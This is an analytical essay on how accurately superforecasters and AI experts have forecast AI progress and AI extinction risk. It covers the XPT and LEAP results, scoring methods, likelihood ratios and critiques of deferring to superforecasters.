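Suppose that many independent events each have a true probability of 3%. One forecaster gives each event 3% and another gives each 0.38%. On average, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by the square of the difference between the forecasts, (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007 per question. The standard deviation of the difference on a single question is much larger, about 0.009. A tournament would therefore need about 680 such questions for the average difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. ACE asked at most about 600 questions over four seasons, and IARPA had aimed for questions with much less certain outcomes.

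A likelihood test makes better use of the results. Each event that happens is 7.9 times as probable under the 3% forecast as under the 0.38% forecast (0.03 ÷ 0.0038), and each event that doesn't happen is about 2.7% more probable under the 0.38% forecast. If the 3% forecast is right, multiplying these ratios together would typically give 20 to 1 in its favour after about 83 questions. This number is lower partly because the standard is less demanding. There is also about an 8% chance that none of the 83 events would happen, which would favour the wrong forecaster by about 9 to 1.

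Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend a logarithmic score for existential risks because it heavily penalises very low forecasts when the event happens. If an event happens, the Brier score is 0.992 for a forecast of 0.38% and 0.941 for a forecast of 3%. The logarithmic penalties are 5.6 and 3.5, and a forecast of zero gets an infinite penalty. With the logarithmic score, the two-standard-error test would need about 390 questions instead of 680, which is still far more than anyone could ask about separate AI catastrophes.

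Waiting won't settle the matter soon either. The superforecasters' median forecast implies a 0.9999 probability of no AI catastrophe by 2030, and the AI experts' median implies 0.9965. If there is no catastrophe by then, the likelihood ratio in favour of the superforecasters' view will be 0.9999 ÷ 0.9965, or about 1.003. Someone who had given the two views equal odds should raise their probability for the superforecasters' view from 50% to 50.1%. Even if there is none by 2100, the ratio based on the forecasts for that year will be only 1.11. A catastrophe by 2030 would favour the experts' view by 35 to 1.

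The 1997 participants' forecasts of nuclear war show how one rare event can change which forecasters look more accurate. Proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat at 5% over 10 years and 11% over 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had happened in the first ten years, the specialists' average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. They point out that nobody knows whether the annual risk was 5% and the world was lucky, or the risk was a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear attack would have been 28%.

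The nuclear forecasts also suggest that a good score over 25 years may not help us choose between longer-range forecasts. The specialists and the others gave almost the same probabilities of nuclear war over 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%).

### Can anyone estimate a risk with no precedent?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. An insurer can count past car accidents, and an astronomer can use physics to work out the chance of an asteroid strike. Extinction from AI has no comparable set of past cases and no established theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't solve this, they say, because nobody can measure a forecaster's skill on unique or very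 rare events. Putting a number on the judgement makes speculation look like measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would do good across a wide range of possible risks.

Tetlock had a similar dispute with Nassim Taleb, a writer on rare events who favours making institutions robust to shocks instead of trying to predict them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reply that protecting against every extreme risk would be enormously expensive. Governments have to choose which risks to tackle first, so they need at least rough estimates of probability.

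A government that avoids putting a number on the risk still has to judge how large it is. If it rejects a costly safety rule because the risk is speculative, it is treating the risk as small. If it adopts only policies that would be worthwhile even at a negligible risk, it will reject some that would be worthwhile at 3%. Explicit numbers also make it easier to see where people disagree.

These replies show why decision-makers need an estimate, but not that any particular estimate is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that nobody can measure the risk applies to the superforecasters' 0.38% as much as to the experts' 3%, so it gives no reason to prefer the lower figure or to conclude that the risk is small.

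### Scoring forecasters against each other

The XPT used reciprocal scoring to try to measure skill without waiting for the outcome. In the method's basic form, organisers divide accurate forecasters into two separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast, so feedback can come within days. If all the forecasters expect the others to look carefully for the right answer, their best strategy is to look for it too. But they could also match one another by colluding or by all picking an obvious number, so the rules have to discourage both.

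Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' estimates, and there is some evidence that it works. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives on questions whose answers could later be checked. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups did better than a control group. But this doesn't show that the method also works on questions about 2100, where no one has had the chance to learn from mistakes.

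In the XPT, participants with higher reciprocal scores, meaning they were better at predicting other people's forecasts, tended to give lower risks. Hadshar reports that the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave 0.24%, although that group had only five people. Superforecasters also had higher reciprocal scores than experts overall. If these scores reflect accuracy, they support estimates even lower than 0.38%.

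The superforecasters' lead, however, came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so they may simply know how their colleagues think. People also tend to assume that others share their views, so a participant who put the risk at 20% would probably overestimate everyone else's forecasts and score badly, even if 20% was right. And if most superforecasters underestimated the risk for the same reason, reciprocal scoring would reward them for expecting one another to do so.

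## What have AI forecasts since 2022 shown about whom to trust?

Some of the XPT's short-range questions have now closed, so we can compare the two groups' forecasts about AI directly instead of inferring their skill from questions about elections and missile tests.

### The first 38 results

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts on the 38 of the XPT's 172 questions that had resolved by then. Its main results on AI come from four of these questions. Three were about how well AI systems would score on standard tests: MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long passages. The fourth was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

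The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened. The last column divides the experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

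Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, where the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Some of their lead on AI may therefore come from optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI.

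Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

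The institute says the simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no change does well on such questions, but it would also give human extinction a probability of zero, so its good score is no reason to trust it about catastrophes.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, from AI or anything else. So the low estimates can't be defended by arguing that the better forecasters in the XPT were less worried. Most of the 38 questions were about subjects other than AI, so the result doesn't show whether people who were right about AI in particular were more worried.

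### How strong is the evidence from four questions?

The ratios in the table are likelihood ratios. The MATH result, for example, was 2.3 times as probable under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be 2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7, or about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress should then be about 98% confident in the experts' view.

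But the four results aren't independent. The same general improvement in AI systems raised all of them, so someone who underestimated it would have been wrong about all four. If the misses are really one mistake repeated, they count as a single result with a ratio between 2.2 and 3.7, which would raise someone's confidence in the experts from 50% to between 68% and 79%. The right figure is probably higher than this, but closer to it than to the figure that assumes independence, because progress on one test usually comes with progress on the others.

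The Olympiad question asked for the year in which an AI would win gold, so it could close early only if an AI won early. If no AI had won by 2025, the question would still be open, and the institute's scoring would have given superforecasters no credit for thinking an early win unlikely. They would have deserved only a little, because that outcome was just 1.07 times as probable under their forecast as under the experts' (0.977 ÷ 0.914). Leaving the question out reduces the combined ratio from 65 to 17, which still favours the experts.

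These ratios compare the groups' views of how quickly AI would improve. Using them to judge the 0.38% and 3% estimates of extinction also requires assuming that faster progress makes AI more dangerous.

### Would faster AI change the risk estimates?

Some of the XPT's participants later answered a survey that provides a rough measure of that step. One question was about the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something similarly transformative arrived by 2070. AGI means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

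| Median chance of AI extinction by 2100 | No assumption | Assuming AGI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI would arrive, so their beliefs about timing mattered a good deal. But the experts' estimate tripled under the same assumption, and the gap between the groups shrank only from about ninefold to sixfold. Even assuming AGI, superforecasters gave a lower risk than experts gave without that assumption. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, as it was when superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument step by step.

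The figures also put a rough limit on the chance the superforecasters gave to AGI by 2070. A consistent forecaster's overall risk must be at least the chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by the risk if it arrives by then. An overall risk of 0.225% and a conditional risk of 1% therefore allow at most a 22.5% chance. The same calculation gives the experts at most 33%. These limits are only illustrative, since the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

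If the superforecasters' only mistake was expecting AI to progress too slowly, correcting it would raise their estimate from about 0.2% to about 1%, still below the experts' 6%. This correction may be too small, because "by 2070" covers both 2030 and 2069, and a person who expected slow progress would mostly have imagined AGI arriving late in that period. AGI in 2030 would give governments much less time to prepare and leave decades more before 2100 in which something could go wrong. Nobody asked the participants about that case separately.

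### Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026

The XPT participants made their last forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so superforecasters might have done better once they had seen what language models could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's later Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) provides a test of this. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel's main report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), uses "superforecasters" to mean people with a record of accurate forecasts.

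In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, which Todd had joined in August 2025, so the comparison largely tests LEAP's superforecasters, not those who took part in the XPT.

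| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd, more optimistic than most: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming problems | Todd, well above every group's average: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
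| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters were very far off on mathematics and programming, even though they were forecasting three years after the XPT and had far more evidence about language models. The revenue forecast was much closer. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

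Todd has a stake in the question because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, though he counts his own misses too. His comparison has the same weakness as the four XPT results, which is that a long list of misses can reflect one mistaken assumption. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who expected a return to the earlier pace would have been too low on nearly everything.

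Some forecasts from the same period did well, so underestimating AI was avoidable, at least a year ahead. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median respondent to a survey about 2025 expected the best FrontierMath score to reach 40%, and it reached 40.7%. The median forecast for OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

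AI experts also underestimated AI progress. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Between 2022 and 2023, surveyed researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task had already moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026).

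Superforecasters came closer than experts or the public on one question about AI. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasting accuracy with a score that superforecasters set in 2024. When LEAP asked when AI would beat that score, the median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concluded that AI had probably already matched superforecasters.

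Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this, partly because the 2024 forecasters couldn't discuss questions or update their answers as superforecasters normally do. Many who gave an early date also said that beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much. Still, the superforecasters' median was the least wrong of the three on the AI question they knew most about. That fits the view that their trouble with AI comes from not knowing the subject well rather than from a fixed tendency to expect little change.

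### Have the risk estimates moved?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026.

Higher expectations of AI's impact haven't produced very high estimates of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts gave AI a 0.3% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050. In the XPT, the AI experts had said 0.35% and 5%, and the superforecasters 0.01% and 0.73%. For 2050, the LEAP estimate is about 2.7 times the superforecasters', and the XPT experts' estimate is 2.5 times LEAP's. The comparison is rough, because LEAP recruited a broader range of experts, including economists and policy researchers, and small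 differences in how a question defines catastrophe can matter. But it suggests that the XPT's experts were more worried than experts in general, and that even a much broader group gives a higher risk than the XPT's superforecasters did.

Choosing forecasters by their accuracy about AI's speed could lead to a far higher estimate of catastrophe risk. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic in Todd's comparison, and one of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Company leaders know what their laboratories are about to release, which helps them forecast the next year but is much less help in judging whether people could keep control of AI systems.

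### Should people still defer to superforecasters on AI?

Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely quickly, argues that superforecasters' views should barely affect anyone's estimate of AI risk. He thinks people earn trust on a subject through a good record in it, strong selection for being right about it, or arguments that hold up when others examine them. In his view, superforecasters have a bad record on AI, and their selection for forecasting skill is much weaker evidence of knowledge of AI than a mathematician's training is of knowledge of mathematics.

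The arguments Larsen had heard from the superforecasters relied mainly on how rarely new technologies cause extinction. He thinks this is the wrong comparison because a superintelligent AI would be more like a new, cleverer species than a new tool. A former Metaculus employee complained in the same online discussion that many skilled forecasters knew almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and had no interest in them.

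Larsen admitted that he knew of no systematic superforecaster predictions about AI's real-world effects, such as revenue, though he doubted they would have been good. The revenue forecast that Todd reports only mildly supports this doubt. Revenue reached $100 billion five months before the date for which superforecasters had predicted $90 billion, a much smaller error than theirs on mathematics.

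One participant in the discussion defended giving superforecasters some weight. The participant argued that forecasting an AI catastrophe requires judgement about regulation, how quickly people adopt new technology and what the technology can do, and that nobody has a proven record in all three. Correctly predicting how quickly AI will master a test may be little evidence of good judgement about the first two. The participant accepted that the benchmark results should shift some trust towards the people who predicted them correctly, but not that we should therefore accept those people's whole view of the future. Others make the stronger claim that extinction from AI would involve a struggle with humanity, and that forecasting who wins a struggle is closer to geopolitics than to computer science.

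Some evidence suggests that forecasts of AI benchmarks and forecasts of AI's wider progress can be wrong in opposite directions. An analysis of an earlier Metaculus tournament with prize money, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Someone who raised all their AI forecasts after seeing the benchmark results would have made the other forecasts less accurate.

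Larsen's argument shows that superforecasters don't deserve trust on AI merely because they are superforecasters. They have twice been less accurate than experts about AI's capabilities, the second time after seeing the first wave of surprises. His argument gives less support to the high estimates of risk. The claim that AI resembles a new species is a judgement about the question in dispute, and no benchmark result tests it. The geopolitical defence depends on the opposite assumption, which is also untested, since superforecasters have never had to predict a conflict in which one side was more intelligent than people.

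Another forecaster in the discussion described a range with geopolitics at one end and chess at the other, where people would ask a grandmaster rather than a superforecaster for the best move. The forecaster was unsure where long-range questions about AI belonged on that range, and the results since 2022 settle this only for questions about capabilities.

### Looking for more informative questions

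In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find early events that would reveal more about catastrophe than benchmark scores do. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. Each gave a probability of AI causing extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change it and had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes assuming that an earlier event had already occurred. Linking events this way produces a branching diagram, the "conditional tree" of the title.

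The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or didn't happen. From these estimates, McCaslin and colleagues calculated each question's value of information, which, like the measure in the adversarial collaboration, shows how much the answer is expected to shift opinion. They expressed the results as a percentage of the maximum possible value and compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

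| Question | Source | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffective, by 2050 | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement, by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, by 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers must shut down an AI that is seeking power, by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% |
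| Success in aligning superintelligent AI | Forecasting site | 0.28% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Forecasting site | 0.14% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The last row is directly relevant to the XPT results. It shows that these superforecasters considered whether machines would match human intelligence almost irrelevant as evidence about extinction, so a few surprising test scores were never likely to change their estimates much. They gave more weight to evidence of concrete harm. The experts also valued such evidence, but gave more weight than the superforecasters did to progress on alignment.

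The sample was only eight people, and they had to make some judgements quickly. All the experts were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the study can't show whether the differences came from forecasting skill, professional training or how worried they already were. Even the best question was worth only about 6% of the maximum.

AI systems may make this kind of work cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several AI models estimate catastrophic risks each week, and estimate how those risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. But the evidence for these models' skill comes from ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on such questions, but that researchers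 still need to learn how their accuracy declines on other kinds. It is also uncertain how well superforecasters' skill on ordinary questions carries over to catastrophic risks.

The next large group of XPT questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). Either answer would again mainly concern how fast AI advances.

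Questions about labour force participation in rich countries and software's share of the US economy may reveal more, because they test whether capable AI quickly changes how societies work. Other questions concern nuclear weapons and disease, but on some of these the two groups' forecasts are too similar for the outcome to show which group was more accurate. For example, both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

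By 2030, the institute will also be able to check whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead differ from the rest in their views on extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest also checking that year whether forecasters who said an event would change their minds changed them when it happened.
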